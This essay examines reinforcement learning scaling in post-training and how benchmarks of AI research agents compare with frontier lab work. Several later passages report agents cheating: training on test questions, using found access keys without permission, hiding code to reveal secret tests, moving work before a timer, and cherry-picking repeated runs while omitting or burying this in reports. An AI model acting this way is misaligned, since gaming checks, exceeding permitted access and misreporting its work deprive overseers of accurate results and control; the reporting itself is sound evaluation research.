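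Later studies support predictable scaling within limits. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) approximates the middle of the S-curve with a straight line, on which each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds the same amount to the reward. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that such predictions vary in reliability with the training mixture and the subject tested. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which used the game Craftax instead of language tasks, found no single law that held throughout training and argues against expecting one for every environment. A lab adding a new kind of task may therefore have to measure the returns for that task separately.

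### The share of training compute

Reinforcement learning used only a small part of the compute for early reasoning models. R1-Zero used about 101,000 chip-hours, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the pre-training compute. Later stages brought the total to 147,000 chip-hours, or about $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The share then rose quickly. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and a similar increase between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4.

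OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, which was unusual for the company. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to post-training. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New post-training methods for reasoning then made it possible to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, though that estimate rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

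Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a model that takes $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training would give the same performance. Post-training's share of the total rises from 1% to 9% in this example, although the lab spends no more on it.

OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, the compute for experiments and enough good post-training data, and was under competitive pressure to release something. This is an outside reconstruction, but it would help explain why GPT-5 was a better model despite its smaller training run. That comparison covers only the final training runs, but OpenAI's total spending on research and development compute probably rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in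 2025.

Epoch AI cites an estimate that reinforcement learning compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pre-training compute to matching it in eight months, so the growth could not stay that fast for long. Epoch AI therefore expected labs to return to larger training runs overall, including for GPT-6. Labs have published too little about post-training compute to show how much its share rose in 2026. Given the growth up to 2025, frontier models probably no longer use 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning could now take a fifth of the compute or most of it.

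### New abilities or better use of old ones

A higher score need not mean that a model has learned to do something new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning by giving them many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

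**pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will solve it at least once in 256 attempts with a probability of 92%. Averaged over many problems, pass@256 is therefore a rough measure of what a model can do at all, while pass@1 measures what it does reliably. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

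| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model was nearly three times as likely as its base model to be right on the first attempt, but it could solve fewer problems in total. The same pattern appeared in other models, in programming and in problems with pictures. On AIME 2024, a base model could solve 23 problems, including all 19 that its trained version could solve. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' wider coverage. For most of the hardest problems, the researchers found that at least one of the base model's correct answers came from valid reasoning, and guessing rarely produces a working program.

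Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the base model sets the limit. Imitating a stronger model, by contrast, raised the whole curve above the base model's. The claim that reinforcement learning improves the search for existing solutions has good support, but the evidence for a strict limit is weaker. On an easier test, pass@256 rose from 96.2% to 97.2% after 150 steps, and in one block of about 50 programming problems the trained model solved one that its starting model had not. The experiments used models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the team left open whether much longer training would change the result.

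One reply is based on longer training. According to Khatri and colleagues, a team at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 chip-hours in a project called ProRL, and reported solution strategies beyond the base model's. Another reply is that the total number of problems a model can solve may fall even while it learns to solve new ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model stopped solving other problems, and these losses increasingly offset the gains.

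This shows that the total combines gains and losses, but failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model couldn't solve a problem. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. Some of the newly solvable problems may have been solvable before, but with a very low chance of success.

Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in 2026. After mathematics training, their Qwen model usually had a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1024, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, where the base model rarely succeeded, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. They also used a language model to sort solutions by strategy. The trained model used fewer strategies per question (2.66 on average, down from 3.24), but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to show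 that a strategy was new, since a strategy the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 answers 44% of the time. In Cheng and colleagues' theory, the gains come from a change in how often the model picks each existing strategy.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. It argues that solving a long problem requires getting every step right, so small improvements multiply. If a solution has 50 steps and the model gets each right 80% of the time, it succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 13. The model has learned no new kind of step, yet it now solves a problem it would almost never have solved before. Training can therefore extend what a model can do in practice by sharpening skills it already has. Whether training can teach a wholly new skill is still unclear, as *When Is Compositional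 Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier experiments.

For most users, pass@1 matters more than pass@256, because they ask once and can't easily tell which of 256 answers is right. When software can generate many attempts and check them, it matters more if training leaves a model unable to solve some problems it could solve before. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how many problems the base model could solve and the trained model can't, as well as the average score.

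The dispute also affects how much credit post-training deserves for progress. If reinforcement learning mainly draws on what the base model can already do, better pre-training should make it more effective. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that models with lower pre-training loss did better after reinforcement learning, with correlations of −0.93 to −0.99 that strengthened as reinforcement learning compute increased. DeepSeek likewise suggests that the mathematics and code in its pre-training data gave the base model plausible solutions to choose from. Gains from post-training can therefore depend on data work that another team did a year earlier.

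### Tasks, checkers and fast text generation

Once a lab has a reinforcement learning method that works, much of the remaining work is engineering. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, and found only slight differences. DeepSeek found that PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning. The ScaleRL experiments show that the choice of algorithm can still matter, but the ScaleRL recipe combines existing methods, and some of its benefit comes from numerical precision and better use of chips.

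Tasks need a great deal of preparation. For R1, DeepSeek assembled 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, along with other material. It left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily check them. Many programming problems came from competition websites that don't publish their tests, so DeepSeek built its own in three steps:

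1. Have an earlier model write programs that generate test inputs, including very large ones meant to defeat slow solutions.
2. Run solutions known to be correct, and discard any test that they fail.
3. Keep the tests that catch solutions known to be wrong.

If a checker is too lenient, the model learns to exploit it, and if it is too strict, correct answers go unrewarded. Checking can also use a lot of compute. A learned checker that scores intermediate steps gives more information than a simple test of the final answer but uses more compute, so *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) treats reward quality as part of the compute budget, alongside model size and the number of attempts.

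Generating the answers is the other large job. R1-Zero's training used 512 answers per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. Because a model writes one token at a time, a few very long answers can leave thousands of chips idle. DeepSeek placed extra copies of the busiest experts on its chips, predicted several tokens at once, and ran the checkers while the model was still writing other answers. Khatri and colleagues let the model keep generating while training updated its parameters, so some answers came partly from a version up to eight updates old. The model reached nearly the same performance ceiling with much less compute.

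DeepSeek's credits list 18 core contributors to R1. Six built and optimised the reinforcement learning system, and ten led work on data, rewards and evaluation for particular kinds of task. The five people who developed or improved the GRPO algorithm were all among those ten. The credits cover only one project, but this division of work is consistent with the large sums that labs have considered spending on training environments.

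Slow checking can also limit what a model learns. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because running the tests took too long. R1 solved 49.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3. On AIME, where checking an answer means comparing two numbers, R1's lead was about 40 percentage points.

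## What paper-style benchmarks ask agents to do, and which parts of frontier work they leave out

Like developers who prepare tasks for reinforcement learning, people who build benchmarks of AI research ability need problems whose results they can score. They also need problems that run on affordable hardware, and conference papers and competitions supply many of these. Three well-known benchmarks of this kind appeared between October 2024 and April 2025. All three test agents, each of which is a language model plus software, called a scaffold, that lets the model run commands, read the output and decide what to do next.

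### PaperBench: replicating conference papers

*PaperBench*, from OpenAI (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), is the most literal version of a paper-style benchmark. The agent gets one of 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, with some clarifications from the paper's authors, and has to write code that reproduces the experiments. It can use the internet but not the authors' own code.

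One of the papers presents a way to train a reinforcement learning agent before its task is known. To replicate it, the agent under test has to set up the simulated environments, build and train several networks, and reproduce the paper's comparisons. The grading is very detailed, with one item requiring the code to sort rewards into 32 bins by rescaling each reward to between 0 and 1, multiplying by 32 and rounding down.

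This paper has 437 such pass-or-fail items. Of these, 306 concern the code, 124 concern whether the experiments ran, and only seven concern whether the results match the paper. The items form a tree, and each branch gets the weighted average of the scores below it:

**branch score = sum of (weight × score) / sum of weights**

Suppose a branch weights code at 3 and results at 1. An agent that gets two thirds of the code right and none of the results scores (3 × 2/3 + 0) / 4, or 50%. An agent can therefore score fairly high without replicating any results.

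Grading one attempt takes an expert tens of hours, so a language model does it for about $66. Its grades match human graders' well but not perfectly.

Each agent had 12 hours on a machine with one Nvidia A10, a modest data-centre GPU. The team then ran the submitted code on a fresh machine to prevent agents from just writing down the right numbers. This run also had a 12-hour limit, but the agents' code took 5.5 minutes on average.

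The best agent at launch used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0%, while OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%. With a scaffold that prevented it from stopping early and prompted it to work in small steps, o1 reached 24.4%. The same scaffold lowered Claude's score to 16.1%, so the ranking of the two models depended on the scaffold.

For a human baseline, the team hired eight people who had or were pursuing a PhD in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. In a longer test, o1 was ahead at first, but its score barely rose after the first hour and people overtook it after about a day. These results are for models from 2024 and are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026.

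### MLE-bench: Kaggle competitions

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), also from OpenAI, uses past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. It includes 75 of the 5,673 completed competitions initially considered.

In one competition, the agent must detect ink in scans of ancient scrolls. It gets the competition's description and data, and has 24 hours on one A10 GPU to train a model and produce a file of predictions. Software scores the file with a fixed metric and compares the result with the scores of the people who entered. The benchmark's main score is the share of attempts that would have won a medal. In a competition with at least 1,000 teams, a bronze medal requires a place in the top 10%.

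During its attempt, the agent can check that its file is valid but can't see its score, so it has to set aside some of its data to measure its progress.

The human leaderboards make this a demanding standard, since only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different competitions. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because human entrants often had weeks or months, while agents can use methods that did not exist when some of the competitions ran.

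OpenAI's o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of MLE-bench competitions at launch, and in 34.1% with eight attempts at each. Wizwand's *Machine learning engineering on MLE-bench (All)*, an unofficial list of scores, shows that an agent called Leeroo had reached 50.67% by January 2026. Wizwand's *Machine learning engineering* lists a best score of 75.8% on a subset of easier competitions in June 2026. Stronger models have come out since, so agents in late 2026 probably do better.

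Success on Kaggle doesn't always carry over to nearby problems. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2026) used medical imaging challenges to test several agents built for Kaggle-style work, including the scaffold behind o1-preview's launch score. Even with models such as GPT-5, most submissions ranked in the 0th percentile against human experts. The failures came from gaps in both medical knowledge and engineering, so part of the difference from Kaggle results is due to medicine rather than machine learning.

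### RE-Bench: short research engineering problems

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, designed seven problems for RE-Bench (2024). According to *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with METR's Neev Parikh, the agent has to make code run faster in some problems, lower a model's loss in others, and raise a model's win rate in the rest.

One task is to optimise a GPU kernel, a small program that runs directly on the chip, and faster kernels score higher. Other tasks include repairing a corrupted model and fine-tuning a language model to answer questions. In most of the tasks, the agent can run the scoring function itself to check its progress. Agents can't do this in MLE-bench.

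RE-Bench has the most thorough human baseline of the three, with 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. Agents from 2024 outperformed people early on but fell behind when both had more time, as o1 later did on PaperBench.

### Which kinds of work the tasks cover

The ratings below depend on what an agent has to decide for itself. For example, a PaperBench agent may write a lot of code for loading data, but the paper already specifies which data to use.

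| Kind of work | PaperBench | MLE-bench | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Thin: rebuild designs that a paper specifies | Thin: choose and combine existing designs | Partial: an agent can change a design to lower a loss |
| Optimization | Partial: one paper on training difficulties, and some tuning in others | Good: tune training to raise a score | Good: lower a loss within a time limit |
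| Data | Thin: one paper on selecting training examples | Thin: clean and transform a given dataset | Nearly empty: data is not the aim of any of the three groups |
| Infrastructure | Empty: no training across several machines | Thin: keep a long job running on one chip | Partial: faster GPU code, but no large cluster |
| Post-training | Partial: many fine-tuning papers, few on language models | Thin: adapt existing models to narrow predictions | Partial: fine-tune a language model |
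| Evaluation | Thin: one paper on predicting performance on unfamiliar data | Thin: measure progress towards a fixed metric | Nearly empty: METR supplies the score |

PaperBench covers little of the post-training work that goes into frontier language models. Judging by their titles and conference topics, 12 of its 20 papers are about reinforcement learning or about fine-tuning and adapting existing models, but four of those 12 are general reinforcement learning papers and another four are about images. Only about five of the 20 are mainly about language models. An agent can replicate every one of them without collecting thousands of checkable problems or building a system that generates millions of answers, which took up much of the work on DeepSeek-R1.

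None of the 20 papers is mainly about a new language-model architecture. The paper in the optimization row is about why networks that solve physics equations are hard to train. Replicating it takes skill in optimization, but the agent learns from the paper what the difficulty is.

The data row probably shows the most serious gap, because the data team was the largest pre-training team in GPT-4's credits. In MLE-bench, an agent decides how to use a dataset that someone else has chosen and documented. The Olmo 3 team started with 252.6 billion web documents and had to work out which 4% to keep.

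*FML-bench* (2025), a rival benchmark, makes the opposite complaint, that MLE-bench emphasises data pipelines, running experiments and formatting submissions, possibly at the expense of a deeper understanding of machine learning. For a test of frontier work, this emphasis is more of a strength, since frontier labs employ many people to build pipelines and keep experiments running. But Kaggle pipelines are much smaller and tidier than those at a lab.

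### How the history weakens the benchmarks

Critics can argue that paper-style benchmarks test the part of AI research academics do, while frontier labs have put most of their staff on other work. A typical paper addresses one question, uses a few chips and reports results on a fixed dataset with a fixed metric. An agent could excel at this work and still be of limited use to the people who train frontier models.

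PaperBench's selection filters remove much of what distinguishes frontier work from academic work. It excluded papers that needed training across several machines, new data from human participants, or closed models such as GPT-4, as well as papers that mainly presented software. It also excluded papers if at least 75% of their authors had affiliations that made collaboration unlikely, such as certain commercial labs. These filters make sense for a test that other people have to be able to run. Labs had also already withheld some of their best results from the literature PaperBench drew on.

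The small scale of the tasks hides both gains and failures. An MLE-bench attempt gets 24 chip-hours, whereas DeepSeek-V3's final run used about 116,000 times as many, on faster chips. With only 24 chip-hours, a method whose advantage grows with compute may look worthless, and MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most pre-training efficiency gains to such methods. An agent could also get full marks for a change like HybridNorm, which failed only when Tencent moved from 1.2 to 3 billion parameters. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* points out that a key dispute about how fast automated research could go is whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones.

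Hardware faults are even less likely to appear. Llama 3's training had about one unexpected interruption per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, an agent would encounter one such fault in roughly 2,100 attempts at MLE-bench, so its score gives almost no information about how well it would handle them.

The agents of 2024 made little use of the compute they had. Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o on MLE-bench with no GPU, one GPU and two GPUs, and it won medals in 9.1%, 8.7% and 10.2% of competitions. The differences are within the noise, and in the logs the team read, the agent never tried to use the second GPU. A stronger agent might benefit more from extra GPUs. But an agent could match GPT-4o's launch score without knowing how to use even one, so matching that score is not evidence that an agent can use thousands.

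The fixed dataset and metric also remove some of the hardest decisions. MLE-bench acknowledges that real AI research may not start with a clear problem statement, and that finding the right data and metric is part of the job. The Olmo team, for instance, had to work out its own way of measuring small models.

These are good reasons to doubt that an agent with a high score could do most of the work at a frontier lab, but weaker reasons to think the score has no bearing on progress. The number of people who do a kind of work is a poor measure of its value, so it is more useful to ask whether an agent that could solve these tasks would speed up the people who build frontier models.

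### What researchers expected in 2024

David Owen put almost exactly this question to eight AI researchers and engineers, four of whom had helped develop large language models at frontier labs or on leading open projects. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, showed them two tasks from evaluations that were then in development:

- Replace the attention in an existing model with sparse attention, fine-tune the model and measure how well it performs.
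- Find and fix a bug in which operations on a GPU interfere with each other's timing.

Five of the eight thought that an agent able to carry out experiments like the first would greatly speed up AI research. Six said the same of debugging. One researcher had spent at least a month implementing different kinds of sparse attention and estimated that such an agent could do 60% of their work. If the agent took no time at all, and compute for experiments was not the limit, the speed-up would be:

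**speed-up = 1 / (1 − share of work automated) = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5**

Another researcher thought the first task would save only hours or days in a project of several months. Saving three days out of 60 gives a speed-up of 1.05. The researchers disagreed mostly about how much of research consists of well-defined tasks, and less about which tasks would be hard for AI. All eight expected coding and debugging to be easier to automate than forming hypotheses or interpreting results.

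Eight interviews are a small sample, and people sometimes misjudge where their time goes. But later developments partly fit the majority's view. Dario Amodei wrote in 2026 that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing almost all their coding to AI, though he is chief executive of Anthropic, which sells that AI. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) quote him in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* but caution that it is unclear how far benchmark results translate into productivity.

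Owen's interviews strongly support PaperBench as a test of work in which someone already has an idea and needs working code, including many architecture experiments and small post-training experiments. Sparse attention is a good example, since DeepSeek later used a form of it in V4. The interviews support MLE-bench less, since Owen chose his two tasks partly because they were closer to researchers' work than Kaggle competitions are.

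The interviews provide little information about data work and large-scale infrastructure. One participant pointed out that none of the sample tasks covered creating or curating datasets, which takes a lot of effort. The same participant said that much of their own work, dealing with problems in large computing clusters, would never appear in a typical paper.

### Improving data with small experiments

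Data work may be easier to automate than its absence from these benchmarks suggests. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by Patel and Han, found that data had contributed more than model design to recent efficiency gains. It includes a response from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who said that many past improvements in training data look like things automated researchers could simply test. An agent could write a new filter, train one small model on the filtered text and another on the original, compare their scores, and try again.

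Testing data filters and mixtures takes a manageable amount of compute. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the largest Patel and Han used, takes about seven hours on one Nvidia H800 at 40% of its peak speed. Thousands of agents working in parallel could test far more filters and mixtures than a human team.

Greenblatt's observation holds well for filtering, removing duplicates and choosing mixtures. Existing benchmarks still test this work poorly, because they mostly give the agent a dataset and ask it to improve something else. But the observation means that benchmark designers could fill much of the gap cheaply by keeping the model fixed and letting the agent change the data.

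Other data work fits this approach less well. Meta found with its practice problems that a gain on a small model can vanish on a large one, so an agent needs to judge when to distrust a small experiment. Small experiments are also of limited use for deciding which experts to hire, what they should write, or whether a supplier's training environments will be worth the price a year later.

In an August 2026 interview with Patel, Ryan Greenblatt argued more broadly that small tasks matter. He thinks companies are probably already using reinforcement learning to train models on miniature research problems, such as improving a GPT-2-sized model on eight chips. He expects the skills to transfer to real AI research, as they seem to have done in mathematics, though he called the likely transfer "pretty good, but not amazing". Part of his reasoning is that machine learning gives quick feedback and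 that separate improvements usually add up.

In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the changes they tested produced a much smaller gain together than expected from their separate gains. An agent that tests one change at a time could therefore overestimate the combined gain from its changes.

If labs train on such tasks, scores on similar benchmarks will probably rise faster than the ability to do other kinds of research. Greenblatt expects AI systems to be far better than people at work with very short feedback loops and only as good as people at the rest. He also thinks much future progress will depend on complicated infrastructure and good intuition about experiments. These benchmarks don't directly test either for more than a few hours at a time. Newer tests, including training speedruns, post-training tasks and open-ended projects, come closer to doing so.

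### Infrastructure as software engineering

PaperBench covers infrastructure least, but much of a lab's infrastructure work is ordinary programming, so programming benchmarks can help show whether agents can do it. SWE-bench contains 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source projects (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). Epoch AI's *AI software progress* tracks software engineering with a separate index. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's overall index but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

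This reply is convincing for the parts of infrastructure that a programmer can test on one machine or a few, including data-processing code, tools for launching experiments and the programs that check answers in reinforcement learning. It also applies to GPU kernels, which RE-Bench tests directly. Moonshot's use of Kimi K3 for such code shows that this skill carries over to frontier development.

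It is much less convincing for problems that appear only in very large runs. More than a third of SWE-bench's problems come from Django, software for building websites. A programmer can usually reproduce a Django bug within minutes and run tests to confirm the fix. Faults like the slow chips in Llama 3's training or the uneven expert load in *No Second Run* are hard to even trace, and a team can rarely repeat the run to test a guess.

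Chan, Padarath and colleagues say that monitoring large training runs relies on rules of thumb and quick interventions, and that there is little data on how well AI systems can help. Two of Owen's eight interviewees stressed the importance of organising training across many machines, but none suggested a concrete way to test it.

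## Tests closer to frontier development, and what they found

Some newer tests give agents far more compute than PaperBench or MLE-bench did, and their goals are closer to those of people who build frontier models. The results depend heavily on the goal. In August 2026 Claude Fable 5 recovered about four fifths of the progress people had made in a contest to train a small language model in fewer steps. In another test it had a similar amount of compute to invent a new training method, but its method was no improvement.

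### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that began in May 2024. Entrants train a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on eight H100 chips until its loss on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28. Whoever does this fastest holds the record. Entrants can change the architecture, the optimizer or the low-level GPU code. The code for every record is public, so anyone can see what changed.

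METR (2026) sorted the 77 records set by March 2026 by where their ideas came from. Together, the records cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted techniques by 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest by 1.6. On a logarithmic scale, the first group accounts for a little over half of the gain and the last for about a seventh. Record 12, for example, was about 30% faster mainly because the entrant switched to a newly released attention library.

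The inventions include Muon, an optimizer that Moonshot later used for Kimi K2. Moonshot's use of it is the best evidence that a race with a tiny model can produce something a frontier developer wants. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions, presumably because entrants were running out of published techniques to try.

Early records mostly came from architecture changes, later ones from changes to attention and to how work was divided between chips, and the most recent increasingly from changes to the optimizer and GPU code. This looks like the common account of frontier work on a small scale, except that data plays no part because the contest fixes the text.

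According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimates that each 1% speed-up took people about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that failed. The race had reached a 33-fold speed-up by then, equivalent to about 350 compounded steps of 1%. The estimate therefore implies about 5,600 hours of work, or nearly three years for one full-time person. METR considers its estimate very uncertain.

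By April 2026, four of the records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated all four ideas as shallow or moderate, though one agent also discovered that the software had been ignoring a setting for months. Four records are too few to show that agents have fewer deep ideas than people, and a random selection of recent human records looks much the same. Nobody has published how many attempts failed or how closely people directed the agents. METR (2026) noted in a July post on measuring AI's contribution to research that such reports are biased towards successes.

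In 2025 researchers turned 19 of the records into a benchmark. The agent gets the code for the previous record and has to match the next one, with or without hints. Agents at the time struggled even with detailed hints. The benchmark tests whether an agent can reproduce a known improvement, which is useful because labs borrow each other's designs. It is becoming a poor test of discovery, because newer models may have seen the records in their training data.

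### Racing with and without the internet

The AI company Prime Intellect ran agents on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. Entrants may change only the optimizer, the schedules, the starting values of the parameters and some other settings. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the company reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did about 10,000 runs over two weeks in May, using about 14,000 chip-hours. Both beat the human record of 2,990 steps, and Opus cut it by 2%, to 2,930. Runs averaged about 1.4 chip-hours, so an agent with eight chips gets a result in about ten minutes.

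The agents in May had trouble coming up with new ideas, and Prime Intellect suspected that they were paying too much attention to other people's entries. For the next experiment, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the company cut off the internet. It tested 18 models in 153 runs, some lasting more than a week. Each agent started from a tuned recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record had by then fallen to 2,600. The score is:

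**share of gap closed = (3,290 − agent's steps) / (3,290 − 2,600)**

Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, so it closed 564/690 of the gap, or 82%. These are some of the results:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Days to reach it | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Kimi K3, with Prime Intellect's scaffold | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% |
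| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,205 | 3,205 | 1.1 | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |

The last column exaggerates the differences between models because some had much more time. After one day, Fable 5 had closed 41% of the gap and Opus 5 had closed 36%. Prime Intellect also ran most models at least three times and continued only the most promising attempt, so the figures show a model's best work rather than its typical work. Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led when the company compared models at equal time, number of experiments or amount of generated text.

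In May, GPT-5.5 beat the human record when it could see other people's entries. In August, without the internet, it closed 8% of the gap in a day. The comparison isn't fair because it had far less time in August, but much of its success in May probably came from building on those entries.

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Nearly all the models found the same useful ideas, which resemble ones already in the literature, and the stronger models won because they ran better experiments. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times and get an average loss below 3.27859, rather than just below 3.28. A recipe with a true average of 3.28 would pass by luck about once in a thousand tries, which implies that single runs of the same recipe vary by about 0.0013. With that much noise, many real improvements are too small to see in one run.

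Weaker models often dropped an idea after one bad run. Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful form of normalisation because of bugs in its own code. Stronger models measured the noise themselves, repeated borderline experiments, and retested old failures when the rest of the recipe had changed. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together, and one late retest saved 31 steps. In ablations by Gundlach and colleagues, separate gains did not simply multiply. These results partly address the worry this raised, since at least the best agents check for such interactions when an experiment takes only minutes.

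The race is therefore a good test of the tuning and experimental skill that a lab's optimization staff need every day, but a weak test of invention. Prime Intellect itself is not sure that the resulting methods would work in a real training run.

A race to train an image classifier on CIFAR-10 gave a similar result. Fable 5 cut the record from 1.978 seconds to 1.828 by training on shrunken images first and full-sized ones later. This technique is common in races on a larger image dataset, but nobody had used it in this one. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't beat the record. Fable's gain first appeared to be 22%, but people who audited its code reduced the figure to 7.6% because the agent had moved some of the work to before the clock started and had looked for faster machines.

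### Post-training small models

In PostTrainBench, an agent gets a small base model and ten hours on one H100 chip to raise the model's score as much as possible on a particular test, such as one of competition mathematics or calling software functions. According to Epoch AI's results page, *PostTrainBench*, the agent gets no starter code and chooses its own data and training method. The final score is an average across four base models and seven tests. PostTrainBench is closer to a frontier lab's post-training work than PaperBench is, and it includes some of the data work that PaperBench omits.

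At launch, the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own post-trained versions of the same models. That comparison favours the developers, who had far more than ten chip-hours. An agent could win in narrow cases, such as a function-calling test on which GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But the agent had only that test to prepare for, while Google had to make a model that is good at many things. Both results predate Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

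Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, submitting a model that someone else had already post-trained, or using access keys they had found to generate training data without permission. Some of these would also be problems in a real lab. For example, a model trained on its test questions looks better than it is, and a team that didn't notice might build on it.

Other models have cheated on METR's tasks too. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than for any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. The estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

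Labs already use agents for post-training. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol did this with fairly vague instructions. An agent inside OpenAI can presumably use the company's data, checkers and training software, whereas a PostTrainBench agent has to assemble its own. An agent that scores low on the benchmark could therefore still be quite useful at a lab.

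### Inventing a method

The tests above all reward improvement by any legitimate means, including well-known ones. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test in which the agent must invent something new. For the first version, Epoch AI chose a recent human paper on self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper. Epoch AI gave each of them a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 GPU-hours, without internet access, and compared their results with SDPO's.

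Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Its share fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared the methods after similar training time and excluded gains that came from violating the spirit of the task. Even that small gain seems to have come from methods that were already known. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and picking the best. If ten runs of a useless method vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best will on average be about 1.5 points above the mean. Fable 5 wrote that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol left its repeats out of its report. Both reports also described in detail mechanisms that did little or were not new, so a person would have to check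 everything.

Newer models came out before Epoch AI finished, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad experiments. None of the models matched the paper's results, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text. These later results are weak evidence about invention, but they suggest that turning a known idea into a working method is still hard for agents. PaperBench tests this skill, so it may be more relevant than its academic subject matter suggests.

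Fable 5 probably did so much better in the NanoGPT race than on InnovationEval because known techniques were enough to close most of the gap, and each attempt took minutes. Compute doesn't explain the difference, since its best NanoGPT run used eight chips for 8.7 days, or about 1,700 chip-hours, fewer than it had for InnovationEval. But InnovationEval covers only one paper so far, and it compares the agents with a human project that succeeded. Most researchers who set out to beat a strong method with 3,000 GPU-hours probably fail too, and Epoch AI did not give people the same task.

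### Research without a fixed score

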